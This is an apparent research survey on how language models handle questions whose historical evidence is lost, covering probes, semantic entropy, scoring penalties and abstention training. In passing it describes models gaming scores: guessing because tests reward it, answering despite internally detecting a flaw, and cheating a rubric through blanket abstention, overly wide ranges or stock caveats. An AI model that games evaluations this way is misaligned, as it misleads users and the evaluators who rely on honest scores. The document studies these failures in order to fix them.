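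Unanswerable questions about history don't always test whether a model recognizes that historical records are missing. One UAQFact question asks who was both the sibling of Nero Caesar, a Roman of the first century CE, and the father of Seti I, an Egyptian king who lived more than a thousand years earlier. The surviving evidence is enough to answer "nobody". Kirichenko and colleagues also report that Llama 3.1 8B abstained on only 38% of a set of history questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. If they made this set as they made their maths set, by deleting the passage each question refers to, the result measures how the model handles missing passages rather than missing records.

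A model that does well on other kinds of unanswerable question may not do as well on questions about lost records, because the clues are different. A question about the 2050 Olympics contains a future date, and a model can spot a false premise if it knows one relevant fact. In SQuAD 2.0, it can read the whole paragraph and see that the answer isn't there. But "What total did the Roman census of 97 BCE report?" has the same wording as the question about 115/4 BCE, except for the date. To answer both correctly, a model needs to know which totals survive.

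A poor score on these tests doesn't necessarily mean that a model will fail to recognize questions the evidence cannot answer, either. Its training data may include both good explanations of why the Roman census dispute remains unresolved and many pages that state one estimate as fact. None of these tests measures which has more effect on the model's answers.

The models tested are also dated. The newest include Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. The more recent GPT-5.6 systems did well on the Mongol names, which is some reason to expect better results from newer models, though not specifically on questions whose evidence is lost.

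UA-Bench could not properly test the question of Augustan Italy's population without changing its labels. Its "data uncertainty" label is for questions that all the knowledge in the world could not resolve, which fits, but the instructions give ambiguity or missing details in the question as the reason. Its "model uncertainty" label is for questions with a single correct answer in principle, which also fits, but the label is meant for cases where the model can't find the answer without tools. A third label, for clear questions whose evidence has not survived, would let testers count how often a model mistakes lost evidence for its own ignorance or for a badly worded question.

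## Looking for signs of unanswerability inside a model

The benchmarks described so far score only what a model writes. If a model can be downloaded, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes before it replies. These numbers can differ between answerable and unanswerable questions even when the model answers both with equal confidence. Researchers have found such differences for questions with missing facts, impossible calculations or false premises, but they have not yet looked for one specific to questions whose evidence has been lost.

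### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations while the model itself stays unchanged. One way to build a probe for answerability is:

1. Collect questions labelled answerable or unanswerable.
2. Run each question through the model and save the activations from one layer, usually at the last token before the reply.
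3. Average the activations for each group, then subtract the answerable average from the unanswerable one. The result is a direction.
4. Score a new question by how far its activations lie along that direction, and classify it as unanswerable if the score passes a threshold.

score = (activations · direction) / length of the direction

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (1, 2) for answerable questions and (4, 6) for unanswerable ones. The direction from the first average to the second is (3, 4), which has length 5. A new question with activations (3, 5) scores (3 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 5 = 5.8. The averages score 2.2 and 7.2, so a threshold halfway between them is 4.7. The new question scores above 4.7, so the probe classifies it as unanswerable.

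Many studies report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen unanswerable question higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

### How far one direction carries

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used this method on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They took 4,000 questions from each of four datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, in which a passage either does or doesn't contain the answer. Directions built and tested on the same dataset achieved F1 scores of 76% to 96%. A classifier with freely learned weights did slightly better on average. But on datasets it had not been trained on, its detection of unanswerable questions dropped by an average of 30%, compared with 7% for the directions.

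Lavi and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects behaviour by adding it to the models' activations, a technique called steering. At the strongest setting, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. When the researchers subtracted the direction instead, the rates were 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction therefore influences whether a model abstains, but adding it to every question at full strength would stop the model from answering most questions it could answer. The effect is partly expected, because Lavi and colleagues had chosen each direction for how much it raised the probability of a reply beginning with "un", the first token of "unanswerable".

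The directions carried over less well to questions without a passage. On SelfAware, they scored 46% to 57% with the old threshold and 71% to 79% with a new one. Choosing a new threshold requires labelled examples of the new kind of question. On CREPE, a set of forum questions with false assumptions, they scored only 59% to 62% even with a new threshold.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, compared different reasons for unanswerability more systematically. They trained probes on six datasets and six newer models, then tested each probe on the other datasets:

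| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with missing information | A different set of such problems | 0.77–0.97 |
| Passages that lack the answer | A different set of such passages | 0.77–0.90 |
| SelfAware | Other SelfAware questions | About 0.995 |
| SelfAware | Maths problems with missing information | 0.46–0.57 |

These results suggest that models represent "nobody knows" differently from "the question leaves something out", which would be useful for detecting lost evidence. But a program that only counted words scored 0.94 on SelfAware, because the dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and use different vocabulary. After Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict, the probe still scored 0.81 to 0.92 within SelfAware, but in three of the six models it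 now also worked moderately well on the maths problems. They conclude that it is unresolved whether models really represent the two cases differently.

They also tested conversations in which a user reveals a task one condition at a time, so that an unanswerable question later becomes answerable. Probes trained on single questions failed on these conversations. At the layers where they normally worked best, they scored 0.20 to 0.55 in three of the four models tested, and they usually judged that the user had said enough one or two turns too early. This matters for history because a user may first ask "What was the population of Rome?" and only later specify Italy under Augustus.

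When models were made to abstain on each question a probe flagged, the share of correct behaviour rose by 15 to 21 percentage points, but a one-line prompt telling them to abstain did 5 to 9 points better.

### Telling ignorance from unanswerability

A probe for unanswerability must separate questions that nobody can answer from questions that the model gets wrong. Wagner (2026) tested this in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* on five models with up to 14 billion parameters. He sorted SelfAware questions into three groups: answerable questions that a model got right, answerable questions that it got wrong, and unanswerable questions.

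The models' confidence in their answers separated the correct answers from the rest, but it barely distinguished wrong answers from replies to unanswerable questions. The probes instead separated answerable from unanswerable questions, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, and grouped the questions a model got wrong with those it got right. This held even when Wagner left all the wrong answers out of the training data.

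Telling model ignorance from lost evidence requires that distinction, but word counts alone scored 0.87 on these questions. CREPE is a fairer test because all its questions come from one Reddit forum. On CREPE, word counts scored 0.59 and the best simple directions scored 0.74 to 0.78, while the models' confidence was close to useless at 0.50 to 0.58. So the activations contain information beyond vocabulary, but much less than the SelfAware results suggest. However, CREPE's unanswerable questions rest on false assumptions rather than missing records.

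### Registering the problem and answering anyway

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues gave five reasoning models maths problems that lacked a necessary condition or had some other flaw. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved. The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the flawed problems. On the rest, they either invented what was missing or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

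Probes trained on 2,000 pairs of problems could distinguish flawed problems from sound ones, mostly with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues also interrupted the models partway through. In more than half the cases that had run to the length limit, the model said "I don't know" at least once when interrupted. When asked why a problem was unanswerable, models often explained correctly, but the question itself revealed that something was wrong. Their explanations therefore show that they could find the flaw when told to look for one, not that they had already noticed it.

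Liu and colleagues then used the probe to decide when to insert a warning that information might be missing, together with an instruction to stop if so:

| Model | Abstained on flawed problems | With probe and warning | Correct on sound problems | With probe and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
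| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The warning itself probably accounts for part of the improvement. But when the model's own "I don't know" at a pause triggered the warning, rather than the probe, abstention in the three models compared was only 42% to 67%, against 61% to 75% with the probe. The activations therefore contained information that the model's intermediate answers did not.

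In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied questions that break a formal rule. One example is the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, though models sometimes answer 0. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated impossible maths and code questions from possible ones with an average AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC for separating hard questions from easy ones was only 0.61, so difficulty does not explain the result.

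Du and Hu compared this direction with the one behind refusals of harmful requests, which they built from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average here was 0.087, an angle of about 85°. They conclude that the models represent impossibility internally, but that this information does not reach the mechanism used for refusals. Almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the low cosine mainly shows that the two mechanisms are not the same. It does not explain why a model answers, and Du and Hu acknowledge that other routes to abstention may exist.

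Their steering experiments are more direct evidence. In Mistral-7B, adding the direction made the model treat some valid questions as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer some impossible questions it had previously challenged. These changes were 33 to 44 percentage points more common than with a random direction. Results in three other models were mixed, especially in maths. On SQuAD 2.0 questions, adding the direction changed behaviour by only 4 to 24 points, and the models abstained too rarely for subtracting it to be an informative test.

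The signal for impossible maths was already present in six models before they had learned to follow instructions, with an average AUROC of about 0.98. Training on text prediction alone can therefore produce the signal, but later training does not necessarily teach a model to act on it by abstaining. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that even frontier models abstained on only 19% to 41% of questions with missing information.

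Signs of unanswerability may be unusually easy to find in maths, because the question itself contains everything needed to see that it has no answer. But a model that says Italy had 2 million slaves may lack any internal sign that no count survives.

### Comparing a small model with a larger one

Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) compared small and large models, and counted a small model's uncertainty as ignorance only if the larger model was confident. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits when a model gives one token all the probability and 2 bits when it divides the probability equally among four tokens.

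Ahdritz and colleagues selected tokens where a small model, LLaMA 7B, had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits, and kept those where a larger model's entropy was either below 0.2 bits or almost the same as the small model's. A probe on the small model's activations could predict which group a token belonged to, with an AUROC of 0.94 when the larger model had 30 billion parameters and 0.93 when it had 65 billion. Probes trained on Wikipedia still scored 0.79 to 0.88 on computer code, parliamentary debates and online questions and answers. When the researchers included tokens that fell between the two groups, accuracy dropped from about 85% to 75% for the larger pair of models.

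This was good evidence that a small model's activations can show whether a more capable model would be confident. But a popular conjecture can mislead the method. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a small model divides its probability equally among four figures for the Roman Empire's population, and that a larger model encountered Beloch's estimate so often in training that it gives 98% to 54 million and 2% to another figure. The entropies are 2 bits and 0.14 bits, so the method labels the small model's uncertainty as ignorance, and a probe trained on such labels would learn to treat well-founded doubt as a gap in knowledge.

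Ahdritz and colleagues also recognised that if the larger model has memorised a passage, its confidence looks the same as knowledge. They therefore tested LLaMA on Wikipedia articles written after its training data ended. This guards against memorised passages but not against repeated estimates, because a new article about Rome is likely to quote the old estimate.

Using a second large model as a check may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In a chemistry example from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, but the answer key gave it per gram. The models shared a convention, and several models might share a popular estimate in the same way.

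Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need a larger model. They put one of the small model's own guesses in front of the prompt and checked whether the model copied it, expecting a model to copy more readily when it doesn't know the answer. This worked moderately well for LLaMA, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71, but failed for the Pythia models. It would also be unreliable for Roman Italy, because a model that treats both 6 and 15 million as plausible might copy whichever figure it was shown, and the method would then mislabel its uncertainty as ignorance.

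### Why agreement between samples is not enough

Another common method asks a model the same question several times and measures how much the answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare the answers by meaning, so that "54 million" and "about 54,000,000 people" count as the same. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the usual calculation. A second model sorts the replies into groups with the same meaning, and p is the share of replies in each group:

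semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here are four invented sets of ten replies:

| Replies | Groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different birthdays for one person | 10 | 2.30 |
| "Italy had 6 million people" six times, "15 million" four times | 2 | 0.67 |
| "The empire had 54 million people" ten times | 1 | 0 |
| "Nobody counted the empire's people; estimates include 46 and 54 million" ten times | 1 | 0 |

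The method catches the invented birthdays, but it gives the same score to a conjecture stated as fact and to a careful account of what historians know, because the model repeats both consistently. HalluScan describes low entropy as a sign of "factual grounding", which would be wrong for the repeated conjecture. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that their method detects answers that are both arbitrary and incorrect, which excludes a number that a model has learned from hundreds of pages, because that number is not arbitrary.

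*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also describes questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer in most attempts. Taking more samples would only confirm which answer the model gives most often.

Semantic entropy can also fall as errors accumulate within a reply. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first unsupported claim in a run with those straight after it. In four Qwen3 models, entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims, although there were almost four times as many of them. If a model invents a population and then uses it to estimate grain consumption, the second number may look more certain than the first.

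Training a probe to predict semantic entropy has the same problem. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes such probes, which avoid the need to sample many replies. But they are trained to predict how much those replies would agree, so an accurate probe would also give "54 million" a low score.

### What a probe for lost evidence would need

A probe for lost evidence would need labels based on the historical record, not on a model's confidence or agreement. Its training questions should include at least these four groups:

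| Question | Does the record contain the answer? | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Census total for 28 BCE | Yes | Correct |
| Census total for 115/4 BCE | Yes | Wrong, or "I don't know" |
| Census total for 97 BCE | No | Varies, or "I don't know" |
| Population of the empire under Augustus | No | The same conjectural number every time |

With equal numbers in each group, a probe that only detected the model's confidence would do no better than guessing. The real set would need hundreds of such questions, and the final test should use topics and periods that were not in the probe's training data.

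The wording of a question must not reveal whether it is answerable. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) shows one way to check this. Its unanswerable questions were about the future and its answerable ones were about the present, so a model could have told them apart by tense alone. The study therefore added 48 answerable questions about the future, such as whether a timer will ring before the hour, and 54 unanswerable questions about the present, such as the result of a covered die. In questions about ancient history, dates are a likely clue because fewer records survive from some periods than others.

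A probe should also beat a classifier given only the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) builds such a classifier from the year, subject, length and keywords, and notes that studies of probes often omit this comparison. Another useful baseline is a classifier based on the model's reply. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), such a classifier with ten features matched or beat probes when models wrote their own answers.

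*Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes public from private information, which suggests a further test. Whether a census total survives is a public fact, so a probe on the activations of any model trained on enough relevant text could in principle detect it, but whether a particular model can recall that total is private to that model. If a probe meant to detect one model's ignorance works just as well on another model's activations, it is probably detecting that the question is obscure.

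None of these studies trained a probe on questions whose evidence has been lost, though those that used SelfAware and Known-Unknown Questions came closest. In October 2026, Kamiński and colleagues still saw a need for a set of such questions with matched wording.

Even a well-trained probe could find only what the model has learned. If a model has never encountered a list of Roman census totals, no probe on its activations could tell which ones survive. But if the training text explained that nobody counted the empire's population, the activations might carry some trace of that explanation even when the model gives the population as "54 million", and a probe could test for that trace.

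## Scoring answers so that guessing does not pay

A model may state a number even if its activations indicate that no count survives, and most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare these tests to an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who guesses sometimes gains a point and never loses one. Likewise, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential tests they checked gave no credit for that answer.

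Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of this work, show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

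### Making wrong answers cost points

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To put the break-even point at a chosen threshold t, set L = t / (1 − t). The average score for answering then becomes:

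(p − t) / (1 − t)

That is positive when p exceeds t and negative when p falls short of it. Take a guess with a 10% chance of being right. Under plain accuracy it gains 0.1 points on average, which beats abstaining. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points, and the same guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.)

| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (lose 1) | t = 0.75 (lose 3) | t = 0.9 (lose 9) |
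|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school exams do it. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, because the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. A tester can then ask the same questions with different penalties and see whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

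They tried this with four models and a simple safeguard. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

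A developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the safeguard, but scoring with the penalty favors keeping it. Most of that reversal comes from how answers are scored rather than from telling the models about the penalty, since the safeguard also raised all four models' scores when the question did not mention it. Stating the penalty still helped. It raised GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

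### Objections to the penalty

Abstaining also throws away right answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, note that a model can be well calibrated on average and still be poor at telling which of its answers are wrong. They simulated such a model and found that cutting its error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers. They would prefer the model to answer and say how sure it is. But if answers can only be marked right, wrong or abstained, "6 million" and "perhaps 6 million" get the same mark. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation, and add that real users rarely state a threshold.

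A stated threshold is also useless if it doesn't affect the model's answers. He, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that a small model trained by an earlier method abstained about equally often at every threshold. With their method, abstention rose from about 19% to 49% as the threshold went from 0.1 to 0.9, so the problem was the earlier training method rather than the idea of stating a threshold.

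*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of false answers, missing knowledge and rewards for guessing, but don't separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure real items with unanswerable ones. The model knows roughly as little in both cases, but the honest reply differs. The census total for 115/4 BCE survives and the one for 97 BCE doesn't, so questions about the two would make such a comparison.

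### Which tests have adopted it

The best-known test that penalizes wrong answers is probably AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 models 6,000 questions and subtracted the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which sets t at 0.5. Only three models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, even though the company had removed the easiest questions. The best accuracy had also risen, from 39% to 68%, so part of the improvement comes from models knowing more.

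Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the ranking. Another 5% depends on how rarely a model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on the questions it doesn't get right. These weights imply that a model with fewer right answers can raise its expected score with less certain guesses. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and abstains on the rest. One more right answer would add 10 / 1,000 = 0.01 points, and one wrong answer would subtract 5 / 500 = 0.01 points, so a guess helps on average if it is more than 50% likely to be right. For a model with only 200 right answers, a wrong one subtracts 5 / 800 points, and the threshold drops to 38%.

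*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that answer from a collection of documents, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which sets t at 0.8. It does not mention the penalty to the products, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists four older tests that dominate model rankings, including MMLU and the maths test GSM8K, and none of them gives credit for abstaining.

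### When nobody has the right answer

All these scores require a grader who knows the right answer, and nobody knows the population of Augustan Italy. Kalai and colleagues mention questions whose answers nobody can determine, but only to explain why accuracy will never reach 100%.

If a tester treated the most popular estimate as the truth, a model that stated "6 million" without qualification would get full marks, and the score would measure agreement with historians. Marking every number wrong would instead penalise a careful reply for giving the rival estimates, but not a bare "I don't know".

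Calibration has the same problem, because measuring it requires known answers. A tester collects the answers a model gave with 70% confidence, for example, and counts how many were right. *KalshiBench* (2025) does this with prediction-market questions, which are settled by later events. Even the best calibrated of its five models, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average gap of 12 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. But if a model gives the low count a 70% probability, no later event will show whether that was too high.

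The nearest substitute is to test the model on a population whose size historians know well, such as England's in 1600. The tester would supply only the kinds of evidence that survive from Roman Italy and check whether the model's range contains the known figure. Provided the model doesn't recognise the place and recall the number, this would show how well it reasons from thin evidence, but not that its range for Italy is right.

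### Why scoring a range doesn't help

Since a good reply often gives a range, it may seem natural to grade the range. Forecasters use the interval score, in which lower is better. For a range from l to u that should contain the true value x with 90% probability:

score = (u − l) + 20 × (distance from x to the range)

The distance is zero if x lies inside the range. The first term penalises wide ranges and the second penalises ranges that miss. (The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the range, here 2 / 0.1 = 20.)

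Suppose one model says that Italy had 5 to 9 million people and another says 4 to 17 million:

| True population | Score for 5 to 9 million | Score for 4 to 17 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 4 | 13 |
| 15.5 million | 4 + 20 × 6.5 = 134 | 13 |

The narrow range scores better if the low count is right and much worse if the high count is right. Without x, a grader can only compare average scores, which depend on how probable the high count is. If 6 and 15.5 million are the only candidates, the narrow range has the better average as long as the probability of the high count is below 9 / 130, or about 7%. A grader who prefers either range is therefore taking a side in the dispute the question is about.

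### What a grader can check

Specialists can check whether any surviving source settles how many people lived in Italy, even though nobody can check the number itself. The claim "no surviving source settles this" is therefore right or wrong like any other answer, and the penalty rule applies to it. With t at 0.75, a model would gain 1 point for making the claim correctly, lose 3 for making it about a number that is on record, and score 0 for "I don't know". The same checks can measure the model's calibration on such claims. If it is 90% sure on each of 100 questions that no surviving source settles the answer, specialists should agree on about 90 of them.

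Graders can also check the rest of the explanation against what historians have published. A simple rubric for Italy has four checks, each worth one point:

| Check | The reply earns the point if it |
|---|---|
| Kind of not knowing | says that surviving evidence cannot settle the number |
| Rival readings | gives at least two readings of the census and the population each implies |
| Defended range | gives a range or several figures, all between about 5.5 and 17 million |
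| Reason | explains that historians disagree about whom the officials counted |

The reply loses a point for each false statement and for presenting an estimate as an established fact. Here are three replies to grade:

> A. Italy had about 6 million people under Augustus.

> B. Nobody can say, because the census totals are lost. Estimates run from 6 to 16 million.

> C. No surviving source settles it. The census of 28 BCE recorded 4,063,000 citizens, but historians disagree about whether that number includes women and children. Italy had about 6 million people if they were counted and about 15 million if they weren't. Most historians prefer the lower estimate.

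| Check | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of not knowing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival readings | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Defended range | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reason | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deductions | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | 1 | 4 |

Reply A may be close to the truth, but it claims more than the evidence supports. Reply B recognises that the evidence is insufficient but gives a false reason. The totals survive, but historians lack a definition of who was included in them, so B would send a curious user looking for the wrong document. A bare "I don't know" would score 0, above A and below B. Reply C omits Hin's middle count, which a stricter rubric could require.

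The weights are a matter of choice, and a user who asks for a single number needs a shorter rubric. The rubric measures only how well a reply reports the evidence and the scholarship, so C would still be a good reply today even if an inscription found tomorrow proved the high count right.

The tester can't follow Kalai and colleagues' recommendation to put the rubric in the prompt, because any mention of rival readings would reveal that the question is disputed. Instead, the tester can put one general scoring rule before every question, answerable or not. For example, a right answer or a correct statement that the evidence cannot settle the question could earn one point, "I don't know" could earn zero, and a mistake of either kind could lose three points.

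### Ways to cheat the rubric

The easiest way to game the scoring is to abstain on every question. Jackson and colleagues calculate that a model that never answered would have ranked fourth of the 36 on their test. Real models don't abstain that often, but in *KGHaluBench* (2026) GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions.

As a control, half of the questions are answerable but sound unanswerable. "How many people received the most widely shared of Augustus's gifts of money?" sounds like a detail nobody would have written down, but Augustus gives the number as 320,000. A model that always answers that the evidence is insufficient would then average 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point per question.

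A model can also game the scoring by giving a range too wide to be wrong. "Between 1 and 100 million" contains the population of Italy, but it is almost useless to the user and fails the range check. Testers can also ask for ranges on questions with known answers, where they can use the interval score to penalise unnecessary width.

Stock caveats such as "ancient population figures are always uncertain" are harder to catch. Yona and colleagues note that when a model hedges everything equally, the user can't tell which answers are less certain. The rubric accepts only a reason specific to the question, such as the dispute about which people the officials counted. If a grader doubts a reason, they can check whether it would explain the uncertainty about another question, such as Athenian grain, equally well. If it would, it is too general. Questions about recorded numbers also help, because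 a model that attaches the same caveat to the reported census total of 28 BCE is not responding to the evidence.

### Can AI models do the grading?

Reading thousands of replies takes people a long time, so most testers use a language model as the grader. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that such graders favour longer replies and often pass fluent ones that contain subtle errors. Kalai and colleagues cite a case in which graders accepted wrong answers to maths problems because they were long. They also noticed that the instructions for one test, WildBench, could lead a grader to give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10 and a reply with factual errors 5 or 6.

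These faults matter more for questions whose evidence is lost, because a good reply is longer than a bad one and a grader could reward the length. Labels designed for short answers don't fit these questions either. Jackson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because it agreed with human graders better than three other models did. It marked each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted, but none of these labels suits a reply that gives two population estimates and explains why historians cannot choose between them.

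There is little direct evidence on hedged replies. The closest figure comes from AbstentionBench, whose grader agreed with human labels 88% of the time but only had to decide whether a model had abstained. If a grader were equally reliable on each of the four checks, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right for only about 60% of replies (0.88⁴). The average over many replies could still be useful, as long as the errors don't favour one model.

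Artificial Analysis takes some precautions when grading another of its tests, which covers office work. The graders are models that answer one yes-or-no question at a time and give no partial credit. The company divides the questions among models from three developers to reduce bias towards replies from a grader's own model family, and it always gives the same question to the same grader.

A tester of historical replies could do the same and also plant replies with known scores among the real ones. Reply B would work well because it sounds careful and its error is a single clause. So would a version of reply A padded with three sentences of general caution. If the grader gives the padded version more points than the original, it is rewarding the caveats.

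## Training models to say why they cannot answer

Researchers can train a model with the same scoring rules by adjusting it towards replies that earn more points. The earliest methods for teaching abstention were simpler. Researchers collected good replies and trained the model to imitate them, which is called fine-tuning.

### Imitating good replies

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, blamed ordinary fine-tuning for some false answers. It trains a model to complete every answer, even when the model has never learned the fact, so the model learns to guess. Their alternative starts from the model's own mistakes:

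1. Ask the model a large set of questions with known answers.
2. Compare its replies with the answer key.
3. Write out the correct answer to each question, followed by "I am sure" if the model got it right and "I am unsure" if it didn't.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result.

LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model, then declined 96.6% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, compared with 12.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. These rates don't measure how often the model was needlessly unsure about answerable questions.

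"I am unsure" also covers both ignorance and lost evidence, so a model trained this way could give the same reply about the census of 115/4 BCE, whose total survives, and the census of 97 BCE, whose total doesn't. Conjectural numbers are a worse problem, because if the answer key puts the Roman Empire's population at 54 million and the model repeats that figure, the training example ends with "I am sure". Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that decides which questions are uncertain without an answer key. It asks each question ten times and marks the half with the most varied answers as unsure. This version would make the same mistake, because a model can repeat a popular estimate all ten times.

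Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, trained models to explain why a question is unanswerable as well as recognize that it is. They wrote 20 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, five for each of four types of unanswerable question: incomplete, about the future, based on a false assumption, and ambiguous. One pair has an answerable question about which fruit is on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy and an unanswerable one about which animal is. The model used these pairs as a guide to rewrite thousands of ordinary questions so that they became unanswerable. The researchers then told it the type of each rewritten question, and it explained what was wrong with the question. They discarded rewrites that were too similar to the originals, fine-tuned the model on the rest, and ran the cycle three times.

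Training made Vicuna, a small chatbot, much better at naming the type of problem. Its F1 score rose from 7.6% to 43.6% on one test and from 12.9% to 44.9% on another. Human raters also found its explanations more honest and helpful than those it gave without the training.

The four types don't include lost evidence, which would be hard to add as a fifth because the method relies on a model rewriting questions to make them unanswerable. Changing "fruit" to "animal" makes the question unanswerable. Changing the date of a census from 115/4 to 97 BCE does too, but changing it to 86/5 BCE doesn't, because that total survives. Without a list of the surviving totals, a model would label answerable questions as unanswerable and then learn from those errors.

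### What a reward for right answers teaches

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A common version compares several replies to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training favours replies with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one. Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times, and a right answer scores 1 while anything else scores 0. If two attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and every other reply has −0.58, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer.

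In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable maths word problems. Afterwards it declined 8%.

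As a remedy, the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for instance by deleting a number that the solution needs. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, and about 87% of a hand-checked sample really were unanswerable. The model earned a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" on these problems and 0 for giving that answer on the others.

| Model | Declined in SelfAware, ordinary training | Same, with 10% unanswerable problems | Correct on school maths, ordinary training | Same, with 10% unanswerable problems |
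|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
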